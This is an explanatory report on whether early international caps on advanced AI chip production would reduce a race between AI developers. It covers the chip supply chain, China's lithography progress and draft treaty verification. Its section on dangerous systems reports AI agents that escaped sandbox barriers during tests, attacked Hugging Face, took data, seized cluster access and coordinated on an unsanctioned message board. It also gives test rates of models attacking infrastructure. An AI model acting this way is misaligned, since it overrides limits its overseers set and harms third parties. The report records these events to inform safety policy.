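# Would tighter international regulation of advanced chip production, put in place early, reduce the risk of an AI race?

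## What would be regulated, and what danger is it meant to prevent?

Under international regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) chip production, states would agree to count, license, cap or stop the manufacture of the processors on which developers train and run AI systems. The idea is modelled partly on arms control, and no such agreement exists. Supporters hope that a common limit on chips would slow the most advanced projects everywhere at once, so that no company or country has to choose between caution and losing to a rival. Some of the most detailed proposals come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, whose researchers think that advanced AI could cause human extinction and want an international halt to its development. So far, governments have mostly kept particular countries from buying chips rather than limiting production.

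### Chips, compute and FLOP

An AI chip is a processor built to do a very large number of simple calculations at once. Researchers usually measure mixed stocks of these chips in "H100-equivalents", after Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip. Compute is the computing power used to train and run an AI system. In training, a computer adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model until its outputs are good. Running the finished model is called inference. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as 1.5 times 0.3, and researchers measure the size of a training run by its total FLOP.

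In the MIRI group's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, need around a week to perform 10^22 FLOP. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, 400 times as much, so the same chips would have needed nearly eight years.

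Developers avoid the wait by adding chips. The defence analyst Paul Scharre (2024) writes in *Regulating AI Is Easier Than You Think* that the most advanced systems train for months on tens of thousands of them. At the rate above, 20,000 H100s running for three months would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly forty times the DeepSeek-R1 figure.

Chips are a target for regulation because AI development needs so many of them, and they are easier to control than algorithms, which can be sent by email. A developer using 20,000 chips needs a building, a large power supply and a seller, and nearly all the leading chips come from factories in Taiwan. However, better methods let a developer reach the same result with less compute, so the MIRI draft would also restrict some AI research.

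### What makes it a race

In this report, an AI race is competition in which developers or states cut safety effort because they fear a rival will get ahead, even though they would all prefer that everyone took care.

Suppose two developers, A and B, compete for a prize worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser. If neither cuts safety, each has an even chance of winning and there is no risk of catastrophe. If only one cuts safety, it wins nine times in ten. But each developer that cuts safety adds ten percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, in which nobody gets the prize and each developer loses 100. The table shows the average results from these illustrative numbers, with A's result first in each cell.

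| | B takes care | B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| A takes care | 50, 50 | −1, 71 |
| A cuts safety | 71, −1 | 20, 20 |

The 71, for instance, combines a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe and winning an average prize of 90 with a 10% chance of losing 100 (0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 100 = 71). A does better by cutting safety whether B takes care (71 against 50) or cuts safety too (20 against −1). B reasons the same way, so both cut safety and end up with 20 each, when they could have had 50 each by taking care. This can happen even if neither is reckless or blind to the danger. Game theorists call this pattern the prisoner's dilemma.

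Trust does not solve the problem. Even if A is certain that B will be careful, A still does better with 71 than with 50. Exchanging promises fails for this reason, so proposals for chip regulation focus on limits that the parties can check and that are hard to evade.

With these values, the trap also requires each developer to think that cutting safety adds less than about 21 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. Above that threshold, being careful is the better choice whatever the rival does, and no treaty is needed. If only one developer cut safety and it won just 60% of the time, the threshold would fall to about six points. A race therefore depends on developers seeing a modest danger and a large reward for haste. Limiting chips wouldn't directly change how they estimate the danger, but it might reduce the reward if scarce hardware left less to gain from rushing.

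Real competitors describe their position in these terms. Scher and colleagues call it a collective action problem and cite Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops frontier models. Musk has indicated that he takes part in the race because others would build superintelligence without him. In late November 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, argued for shared limits so that cautious companies would not be at a commercial disadvantage, the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Україна reported in *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*.

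### From reporting to a ban

"Tighter regulation" can mean a form to fill in or a closed factory. The main options, from mildest to strictest, are these:

1. Reporting of output. Chipmakers tell an authority what they have made and where it went. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a version in which firms document every transfer and storage of components along the supply chain.
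2. Registration of each chip. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a registry in which every state-of-the-art chip has a unique identifier, possibly one that the factory builds in. Under the scheme in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), authorities would follow each new chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to its installation in a controlled facility.
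3. Licensing of buyers. In Scharre's version, only authorised computing providers could acquire large numbers of advanced chips, and only licensed AI companies could use enough of them to train the most capable models.
4. Limits on chipmaking equipment. States restrict the supply of critical machines and materials to chip factories, or "fabs". Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, give as examples silicon wafers and the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits.
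5. Production caps. Fabs may make only an agreed number of AI chips, or only approved designs, and inspectors check.
6. A ban. Barnett and colleagues sketch a "Chip Production Moratorium", a worldwide pause in the production of new AI compute.

The first three measures let authorities know where chips are and who uses them, and licensing can keep chips from some users, but none of them by itself limits how many chips factories make. Only equipment limits, caps and a ban do that. The stricter measures still depend on the milder ones, since authorities cannot enforce a cap without counting chips. The milder measures can also include a conditional ban. The scheme in *How to Catch a GPU*, for example, would halt production at any fab that the authorities could not track.

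A stricter measure can be easier to verify than a looser one. Barnett and colleagues rate the technical readiness of a verified fab shutdown as "high", because satellite images and electricity use can confirm it. They rate inspections that check how many chips a working fab makes, or which designs, as only "medium". This seems right, because it is easier to tell that a factory has shut down than to know what it is producing. But a ban would also stop chips for uses that nobody considers dangerous, so it could be politically difficult even if it is technically easy.

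The moratorium would stop chip production itself, whereas many other proposals that mention chips aim to regulate their use. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24, and requires any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared and monitored facility. It tracks new production mainly so that chips do not end up outside that system. Similarly, Andrea Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, called in a 2026 essay for Persuasion for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans, and pointed to the narrow chip supply chain as the means of enforcing it.

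### Shared limits and export controls

An export control is a national rule that forbids sending goods or technology abroad, or requires a licence to do so. Scharre recounts that by September 2024 the United States had banned sales of the most advanced chips to China and had joined Japan and the Netherlands in restricting sales of chipmaking equipment there. These rules regulate chip supply tightly, but they left the countries that imposed them free to build as much computing capacity as they liked.

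A shared limit is meant to move both players into the cell of the table where both take care, while an export control is meant to raise the odds that one particular player wins. An export control may give the leader room to be careful, or it may make both sides hurry. Because the two policies work differently, evidence about one does not directly apply to the other.

A shared regime differs from export controls imposed on other countries because the states that write its rules must also follow them. The two are easy to confuse because a shared regime also needs some rule to keep chips from reaching outsiders. The MIRI draft includes export controls aimed at states that don't join, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes members sharing a list of restricted countries and, in effect, needing licences from an international authority.

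*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares two futures. In one, states jointly build the ability to stop dangerous AI work (an "Off Switch") and eventually use it. In the other, the US government races to develop advanced AI and control everyone else's. The paper rates the risks of war and of losing control of AI as low in the first and high in the second. These ratings are judgements, and Barnett and Scher openly favour a halt. They still rate the risk of misuse by malicious actors as low in both futures, because a single national project could also keep powerful systems out of other hands.

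### Do dangerous systems already exist?

Barnett and Scher list four catastrophes: loss of control, misuse, war between great powers and the locking-in of a harmful political order. The first two involve the AI system most directly. Here, a "dangerous system" means one that can cause large-scale harm through misuse or by acting outside human control.

The case for early regulation assumes that dangerous AI systems still lie ahead. Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that the world must stop "before dangerous AI systems have been trained". A few months earlier, Barnett and colleagues had argued for a production moratorium partly because the hardware for dangerous AI might not exist yet. The events of 2026 make both statements hard to accept as written.

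The first danger is misuse. OpenAI grades its models under its own Preparedness Framework, whose "Critical" threshold calls for stronger safeguards even during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended real-world critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone. OpenAI first placed a model at this level in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026. In expert-led tests, the model, GPT-6 Astra, had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

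Two days later the company released the model broadly, with strengthened protections, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). It planned to give a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced cyber capabilities first. Anthropic, a rival developer, had already withheld its Mythos model from wide release in April because of its capacity for cyberattacks, according to Miotti's essay in Persuasion.

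A Critical rating describes what a model can do, not whether it has harmed anyone. It is also a company's rating of its own product, by its own definition. OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and other layers of protection apply if it fails to refuse. But if a system is safe only because of its safeguards, it still has the dangerous capability, and the risk depends on how well people contain it.

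The evidence on control comes from an actual incident. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with fewer safeguards than its public products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) got around the barriers that cut them off from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. They were largely looking for ways to pass the test. They took a limited amount of private data and also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

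An independent review by the research institute METR found that roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face directly and about 1,200 exchanged messages on an unsanctioned message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

A United Nations scientific panel on AI uses "loss of control" for a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, according to the Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The same article quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who counts the July events as a clear case. OpenAI itself called them a "warning shot". Russell is surely right that humans failed to constrain the agents, because the barriers failed and OpenAI connected its own agents with the break-in only on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face. But the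 evidence suggests that humans could still stop them, since OpenAI shut the activity down once it understood what was going on. The company reported no effect on its customers' data.

The two episodes are separate. OpenAI states that Astra took no part in the July incident, which was mainly caused by an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. In later tests designed to tempt models to attack the surrounding infrastructure when they could not solve a task, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards tried to do so in 56% of runs and Astra in none. So the model with the Critical rating behaved better in these tests than a weaker one. A more capable model does not necessarily behave worse, and a limit on chips would at most affect capability.

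Not every alarm raised in 2026 has proved justified. After outages in November at Microsoft, the US aviation authority and JPMorgan Chase, the US homeland security secretary relayed a suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible. Investigators and the companies traced the outages to a router installation, a software bug and a network-capacity fault, as IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reported.

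Taken literally, the condition "before dangerous systems exist" can probably no longer be met for cyber capabilities. This record contains no large-scale harm and no system that humans were unable to shut down, but people inside the industry warn of worse. In a September essay quoted by IBTimes UK, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that in 6–12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says new capabilities may appear once models reach a certain score on a measure of how well they predict text, and that he does not know what those capabilities would be. Both men have reason to know, but they also lead companies that shape the rules they are asking for.

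As long as no dangerous model exists, it is enough to prevent one from being trained. Once one exists, Scher and colleagues argue, governments must also control how it is run, which takes more invasive measures. A production limit cannot recall a finished model or remove chips already in data centres. It can affect the supply of future chips, and in 2025 Barnett and colleagues cited forecasts that AI compute would grow tenfold within two years and a hundredfold by 2030. The narrower question is therefore whether a limit on chip production that binds all the main competitors, adopted before anyone builds systems markedly more dangerous than those of 2026, would weaken their incentive to trade safety for speed.

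## Why does advanced chip production offer a point of control, and how firm is it?

A limit on chip production can bind every competitor only if none of them can get advanced chips outside it. Most countries can't today, because making an AI chip takes several steps that only a few firms in the world can carry out. China is the exception, since its fabs already make AI chips on imported Dutch machines. Forecasters disagree by several years or more about when China will be able to build such machines itself.

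### From design to data centre

The American company Nvidia leads the design of AI chips, the first step in producing them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) puts its share of the market for data-centre graphics processors at over 90%, using sources from 2021 and 2023. American firms' share of chip design as a whole is much lower, at 46% of global revenue in 2021, according to *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* (Kwang and Lee). Nvidia's lead partly reflects what customers prefer, and customers who lose access can switch. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says that the company's share of the Chinese market for AI processors has fallen to zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Chinese cloud companies now mainly buy chips that Huawei designs.

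A fab makes a chip by printing billions of tiny switches, called transistors, and the wiring between them onto a silicon wafer, layer by layer. A lithography machine prints with light, and shorter wavelengths print finer lines. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines typically use light of 193 nanometres, or millionths of a millimetre. The best, called immersion machines, put a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the focus. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines and has an estimated 98.7% of the immersion DUV market, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. An EUV machine costs more than $200 million and an immersion DUV machine close to $90 million, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*.

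A fab without EUV can still make fairly advanced chips by exposing the same layer several times, which is called multipatterning, but each extra exposure can introduce defects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chip has 20 critical layers and each exposure ruins 1% of the chips. Then 82% of the chips survive with one exposure per layer, but only 45% survive with four. A lower yield, the share of chips that work, makes each good chip more expensive.

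ASML's position would be hard to copy because it depends on so many other firms. The forecasting group AI Futures Project, in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, counts 5,100 suppliers to ASML and more than 100,000 components in each EUV machine. The optics come from a unit of the German firm Carl Zeiss that works exclusively with ASML, and the lasers come from Trumpf, also in Germany. Commercial development of EUV began in 1997. The first consumer products containing EUV-made chips went on sale in 2019, according to VerWey (2024), in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*. In between, three of the largest chipmakers, TSMC, Intel and Samsung, invested in ASML to keep the work going.

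The machines then go to the fabs. Engineers name each generation of chipmaking after a length, such as 7 nm. Smaller numbers mean more advanced chips, although they no longer match the size of anything on the chip. Sastry and colleagues report that in 2020 Taiwan's TSMC had about 90% of the market for making other companies' chips at 10 nm and below, and South Korea's Samsung had the rest. TSMC started 7 nm production in 2018 and now makes chips at 2 nm.

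An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor and feed it data quickly. The main makers are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Advanced packaging joins the memory and processor into one unit, and TSMC does much of it for Nvidia. Ordinary packaging is far more widespread, with plants in China, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia, Vietnam and the Philippines.

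Finally, manufacturers such as Taiwan's Foxconn and Quanta mount the chips in servers, often eight to a machine. Many electronics firms could do this work, so a limit on this step alone would work poorly. Outside China, most of the data centres able to train large models belong to Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

Most of these market shares are several years old, so they are only a rough guide to the market in 2026. But ASML still has a monopoly on EUV, which by itself gives the Netherlands a say over nearly all leading-edge chips.

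### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can regulate AI through compute because it has four useful properties. Outsiders can detect it, its owners can exclude others from using it, anyone can measure it, and it comes from a concentrated industry. They compare it on these points with the other things that go into an AI system, and with the finished model:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
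|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements and do not come from a measured scale. Each "High" for compute also comes with conditions.

Large AI data centres are easy to detect because they use so much electricity. Amazon's cloud business announced a cluster of 20,000 H100s, which would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, storage and networking. Only about 140 data centres of roughly 100 megawatts existed in 2023. However, most large data centres contain ordinary computers, and satellite images don't show what the machines inside are calculating. A developer could also put a data centre underground, at a higher cost, or spread training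 over many smaller sites if the methods for that improve.

A rule on chip production avoids part of this problem, because regulators would have to find advanced fabs, and there are far fewer of those than data centres. ASML installs its own EUV machines, so it should know where they all are.

Chips differ most from algorithms in how easily their owners can exclude others. A chip's owner can disconnect an unwelcome user, and two people can't use the same computing power at the same time. Neither is true of a published algorithm. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method. Access to data is also hard to restrict once it is public.

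But a seller can exclude only the buyers that the rules name. The US House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* found that Chinese chipmakers were aggressively acquiring advanced DUV machines that the rules barred only for certain companies. Knowledge is even harder to contain. China has hacked ASML several times, according to the AI Futures Project, and people working on China's EUV project said their prototype would have been "nearly impossible" without the knowledge of former ASML employees. So sellers can withhold the machines, but the knowledge needed to build them leaks much as algorithms do, though more slowly because much of it is practical skill that engineers learn on the job.

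Compute is also easy to quantify, since an inspector can count chips and test their speed, memory and connections. But the count must allow for quality. Nvidia's best AI chip has about four times the computing power of Huawei's best, so the same cap on the number of chips would allow Nvidia far more computing power than Huawei. Even an exact figure for compute gives only a rough idea of what a model will be able to do. More compute reliably reduces a model's average error on its training task, but particular abilities can appear suddenly.

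For a production limit, concentration matters most. Haydn Belfield, also a lead author on the paper by Sastry and colleagues, compares the chip industry with the nuclear one in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of states that control exports of nuclear technology, keeps a list of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and weapons uses. Each good on that list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three.

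This comparison is a good argument that a chip agreement could start with fewer companies than nuclear export control must cover. It is weaker evidence that the number will stay small. A market may have one supplier because nobody else can do the work, or because nobody else can do it profitably while the leader is selling. If the leader stops selling, a government may pay for a worse and more expensive alternative. Sastry and colleagues mention in a footnote that some people thought fabs could make high-end chips without EUV, though much less efficiently. China now makes high-end chips this way.

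Belfield also says the case for his proposals would be much weaker if more compute stopped producing better models, if algorithms improved significantly, or if developers learned to train models across scattered sites. The same few firms might still make all the best chips, but controlling the chips would then give less control over AI.

### How many AI chips can China make?

China's most important AI chips are Huawei's Ascend processors, which Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) makes with a 7 nm-class process and without EUV lithography. World Journal's *華為逆襲 今年AI晶片出貨將倍增* cites Wall Street Journal interviews with people familiar with the matter, who said Huawei will ship about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, twice as many as in 2025. About half would be from its newest line, the Ascend 950. If Nvidia's best chip does four times the work of Huawei's best, the whole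 year's shipments would equal at most 375,000 of Nvidia's best chips. The research firm Bernstein estimates that China had 14% as much AI computing power as the United States in 2025.

Chinese chipmakers want to raise monthly output of advanced wafers from about 30,000 in 2025 to more than 500,000 by 2030. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the AI developer DeepSeek, told investors that Chinese AI chips are only two years behind American ones and that the real problem is how many fabs can make. He expects that shortage to ease considerably in about five years.

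Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC gets substantially fewer good chips from each wafer than TSMC does with an equivalent process. The problem is worse for large AI chips than for small phone chips, because a larger chip is more likely to contain a flaw. Even after a sixteenfold rise in wafer production, SMIC would therefore make far fewer good chips than TSMC would from the same number of wafers, unless SMIC's yield improved a lot.

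Memory may be a tighter limit than processors. No Chinese company makes high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume yet, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). CXMT, China's main maker of ordinary working memory, has reportedly begun "risk production" of HBM3E, making early batches before the process is proven. Huawei ships chips with its own brand of HBM but does not say who makes it, so outsiders can't easily tell how long the supply will last.

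A shortage of lithography machines doesn't seem to be holding Huawei back at the moment. By early 2026 Chinese chipmakers had received about 343 ASML immersion machines, according to an American think-tank report described by the Russian technology site iXBT in *Китай накопил 343 установки ASML для выпуска 7-нм чипов* (2026). About 270 of them are NXT:1980i models, which can make both 7 nm processors and an older kind of HBM. With the right supporting equipment, one such machine could support production of more than 100,000 Ascend 910C-class chips a year, so 15 would be enough for 1.5 million. All 270 could in theory support 27 million.

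The real number would be much lower, because Chinese fabs also need these machines for phone processors, memory and many other products, and newer chips may need more exposures. Still, the gap between 15 and 270 is so wide that low yields, scarce HBM and shortages of other equipment look like better explanations for Huawei's limited output. The AI Futures Project writes that China can't expand its 7 nm production without imports or sufficiently advanced domestic machines. That is probably right for the 2030 target, but the existing fleet seems able to support several years of growth first.

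The point of control is weaker than ASML's market share suggests, because stopping sales of new machines does not affect those already in Chinese fabs. These machines need maintenance and spare parts, which ASML could withhold. But Chinese fabs have been preparing for that by hiring outside engineers and buying parts on the grey market, according to Tom's Hardware.

### China's own lithography machines

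News reports in July 2026 said that China had started mass-producing its own immersion DUV machines. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the maker is Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, a state-owned company that took in engineers from two earlier Chinese lithography firms (*China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, Reuters report in The Straits Times). The company planned to make about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. *China's DUV machines threaten ASML's chip monopoly*, published by Capacity, puts ASML's capacity at about 130 immersion machines in 2026 and an estimated 169 in 2027, so the Chinese plans equal about 4% and 12% of ASML's capacity in those years.

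Five machines is a small number to call "mass production". The Chinese tool reportedly prints 28 nm-class features in one exposure and can reach 7 nm through multipatterning, but nobody has shown it in public or said how many wafers it can process in an hour. ASML's flagship immersion machine processes 330 wafers an hour and aligns successive layers to within 2.5 nanometres. Analysts at the bank JP Morgan pointed out that a chipmaker needs a machine to stay accurate, fast and reliable over thousands of wafer runs, which can't be shown with only a handful of machines.

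Reports differ on whether the first machines have reached customers. The Taiwanese trade newspaper DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) says that Aishengna had delivered five by the end of July, while Reuters expected deliveries later in the year. Either way, the machines first go through validation, in which a chipmaker tests whether they are good enough for its production line.

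The Chinese machines also depend on Japan for many critical components, and delays at Japanese suppliers limited the 2026 plan to about five machines, Tom's Hardware reports. Reaching 20 machines in 2027 depends on a domestic parts industry that does not exist yet.

China is much further from making its own EUV machines. Chinese engineers completed a prototype in early 2025 that fills nearly an entire factory floor, according to a December 2025 Reuters investigation cited by TrendForce (2026). The prototype includes parts from old ASML machines. It generates EUV light but has not made a working chip. More than 3,000 researchers reportedly work on the programme.

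The project still has far to go on the light source. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts of EUV output, compared with roughly 600 watts in ASML's production machines. All else being equal, a machine with one-sixth of the light would need six times as long for each exposure.

A start-up called Langdao Silex showed another EUV light source at a Shanghai trade fair in autumn 2026, but did not switch it on. The company claims more than 15 watts and over 100 hours of continuous operation, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. Langdao seems to measure the power where the light is created, while ASML measures it after some has been lost, so the claimed figure may overstate the machine's power relative to ASML's. The company expects to need three to five more years to commercialise it. UDN's *陸產EUV光源樣機現身了 朗道燧岩展出高端曝光機心臟*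 reported that about 90% of the parts are Chinese, and that staff at the fair said Chinese versions of the rest are less stable than imports.

Besides a light source, a lithography machine needs extremely precise mirrors and moving stages. ASML had early EUV machines from 2006, but chipmakers did not start commercial production with them until 2019. That delay is a good reason not to read the Chinese prototype as a sign that the monopoly is about to end. Another reason, according to *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, is that heavy state funding in China often leads to duplicated work and to projects that survive on political support after they have failed technically.

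Other parts of the supply chain have proved easier to replace. Chinese fabs bought 35% of their equipment from domestic suppliers in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier. The share passed 40% for machines that etch patterns into a wafer or deposit thin films on it. It was 25% for measuring equipment and only 18% for lithography, mostly in machines for older chips and packaging. Naura, a Chinese company, is already the world's fifth-largest equipment maker.

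Chipmaking chemicals can be as hard to replace as the machines. Photoresist is the light-sensitive coating that records the pattern on the wafer. Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the market for the type used in immersion DUV, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026). A fab using a fully Chinese lithography machine would still depend on Japan if it had to import the coating.

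The hardest steps to replace appear to be EUV lithography, its light sources and optics, advanced photoresist and, for now, HBM. Chip design and server assembly appear easiest. SMIC has shown that a latecomer can fabricate 7 nm chips, but only with ASML's machines.

### How long will the concentration last?

Published estimates of China's progress differ widely:

| Source of the estimate | Domestic immersion DUV | Domestic EUV |
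|---|---|---|
| UBS, a Swiss bank (2026) | Volume production in two to five years | No match for ASML's best machine this decade |
| Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis (March 2026) | Fully domestic by 2030 | Pre-commercial machine by 2030 |
| The Chinese government's target | – | First chips by 2028 |
| People whom Reuters interviewed (2025) | – | First chips more likely by 2030 |
| AI Futures Project (June 2026) | 7 nm chips at commercial scale in the mid-2030s | 5 nm chips at commercial scale in the late 2030s |

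Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of success. China could make its first EUV chip in 2030 and still need until the late 2030s to make millions of them at an affordable cost. UBS's estimate of two to five years for DUV might refer to machines for 28 nm chips, which are much easier to make than 7 nm chips. The later dates matter more for a production limit, because an AI developer would need hundreds of thousands of chips to get around it, not a few working ones from a laboratory.

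The AI Futures Project has published the most explicit method. It asks how long ASML and the rest of the industry took to get from one stage to another, and assumes that China will take the same time. For 7 nm DUV it makes two kinds of calculation:

1. The global industry needed 30 years from its first DUV research tool in 1988 to commercial 7 nm production in 2018. China's leading lithography firm, SMEE, started in 2002, which gives 2032. Measuring instead from the first commercial machine of a certain type gives 27 years for ASML and a Chinese starting date of 2011, hence 2038.
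2. The best Chinese DUV machine of 2025 resembled what ASML had in 2007. ASML needed another 8 years to ship a machine capable of 7 nm, and 11 years passed before TSMC used it commercially. That gives 2033 to 2036.

The same approach puts commercial EUV between 2037 and 2044. These ranges look precise, but they rest on the history of a single company.

There are good reasons to expect China to need less time than the 30 years ASML took. ASML spent years on approaches that failed, such as using xenon instead of tin to produce the light, and Chinese engineers can skip them. They can also take apart ASML machines, hire people who built them and rely on state money when private investors won't pay. Some of ASML's 30 years also had little to do with technical difficulty. Nobody needed 7 nm chips in 1995, and the industry worked through the generations in between because each was profitable. A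 country that aims directly at 7 nm could probably save some of that time. AI systems may also speed up the work through better simulations and software, which would make chip controls less useful for slowing AI down.

Other differences work against China. ASML could rely on Zeiss and Trumpf, which were already world leaders, and on TSMC as a demanding test customer. China's suppliers have less experience, and its chipmakers have usually chosen ASML machines over domestic ones when they could get them. The head of a lithography machine project also can't create a photoresist industry by decree, however much money the state provides.

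It seems reasonable to guess that 7 nm chips will be produced on Chinese machines by the mid-2030s, with a fair chance that this happens several years earlier. Commercial Chinese EUV before 2030 looks very unlikely. That would leave the present suppliers in control of the world's best chips for most of another decade, although they could lose control of HBM sooner if CXMT's trial production goes well.

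The United States, the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea don't have the same control over weaker chips as they do over the best ones. China can already make AI processors at 7 nm and has the machines to make more, and developers can partly compensate for weaker chips by using more of them. An agreement among only those five countries could therefore cap the best chips for everyone, but not China's total computing power. A production limit would have to include Chinese fabs from the start to bind all the main competitors. Every year of delay adds to the capacity that the five countries can't shut off.

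## How would an international regime on chip production work?

The most detailed proposal, a draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI, would have China and the United States as its two founding members. It has the articles, deadlines and numerical thresholds of a full treaty, but it leaves many definitions to annexes that haven't been written yet. A closely related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that argues for a worldwide halt to advanced AI development.

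The two texts divide power differently. In the draft agreement, the United States and China form an Executive Council, which other important states may join later. The council can amend the agreement only by consensus, so either country can block a change. A Coalition Technical Body (CTB) keeps the records and coordinates inspections. The draft treaty has a council of 15 states, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. A simple majority of the 15 can order an inspection, so they could send inspectors to an American or Chinese site over that country's objection.

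### What inspectors would watch at the fab

In both texts, monitoring starts at the plants that fabricate the processors and those that make the HBM stacks. Inspectors then follow the parts through testing, packaging and assembly into servers. They also track key inputs, such as EUV lithography machines, to prevent anyone from setting up a secret second supply chain.

An international regime would have few plants to monitor. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the number of plants that make cutting-edge AI chips at fewer than 20. According to If Anyone Builds It's notes on the treaty's production article, most AI chips are made with versions of TSMC's 5 nm process, which probably only two or three plants support.

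Those plants also make phone processors and other chips that the regime would not regulate. For now, inspectors could identify AI chips by their large amounts of HBM and by circuits specialised for multiplying matrices, the main calculation in today's AI models. Designs will change, so the definition of an AI chip would need regular revision. Belfield, using an estimate from earlier work with Sastry and colleagues, puts state-of-the-art AI chips at less than 1% of all chips at the most advanced process generations, and at fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. A strict regime for AI chips could therefore leave nearly all of the industry's output unregulated.

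If inspectors count memory as well as processors, they can check one total against the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each AI chip needs six stacks of memory and a packaging plant reports 30,000 finished chips. It should have used 180,000 stacks. If the memory makers' records show they sent the plant 186,000, the plant must account for the other 6,000, enough for 1,000 more chips.

The regime would also need to track rejected chips. Suppose a fab makes 60,000 processors and writes off 24,000 as faulty, but 600 of those work. The fab then has 600 unrecorded working processors, equal to 1.7% of the 36,000 it declared. The draft agreement treats broken and surplus AI chips as working chips until the CTB has certified their destruction. That rule would also have to cover processors that fail factory tests to close this gap.

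Neither text limits output from the start. Production stops only at plants that inspectors cannot track, and it may resume once they can. The draft agreement also lets the Executive Council cap the number of AI chips made each year. The cap should leave room to replace ageing chips and to expand modestly for approved uses, but not to build up a stock that a country could use to race ahead after leaving the agreement. The draft treaty's production article has no such cap.

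A limit on production is therefore optional even in the most detailed proposal, which mainly limits training and research. However, the draft treaty's research rules also restrict work on better AI chip designs and fabrication methods, so chips would stop improving even if their number kept growing.

### Following a chip to its data centre

Suppose a company in a member state orders 1,000 new chips. The draft agreement presumes the sale is acceptable, but the company's government must give the CTB at least 14 days' notice before the chips move. The CTB must approve the transfer, and inspectors may watch it. The chips then go to a declared facility, where the company can use them for permitted work.

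Each member state submits a register of its chip clusters within 120 days of the agreement taking effect and updates it at least every 90 days. The register gives the location, type and number of chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. Inspectors can use serial numbers to detect whether someone has swapped a fast chip for a slow one, which they would miss if they only counted chips. The connections matter because training needs chips that exchange data quickly.

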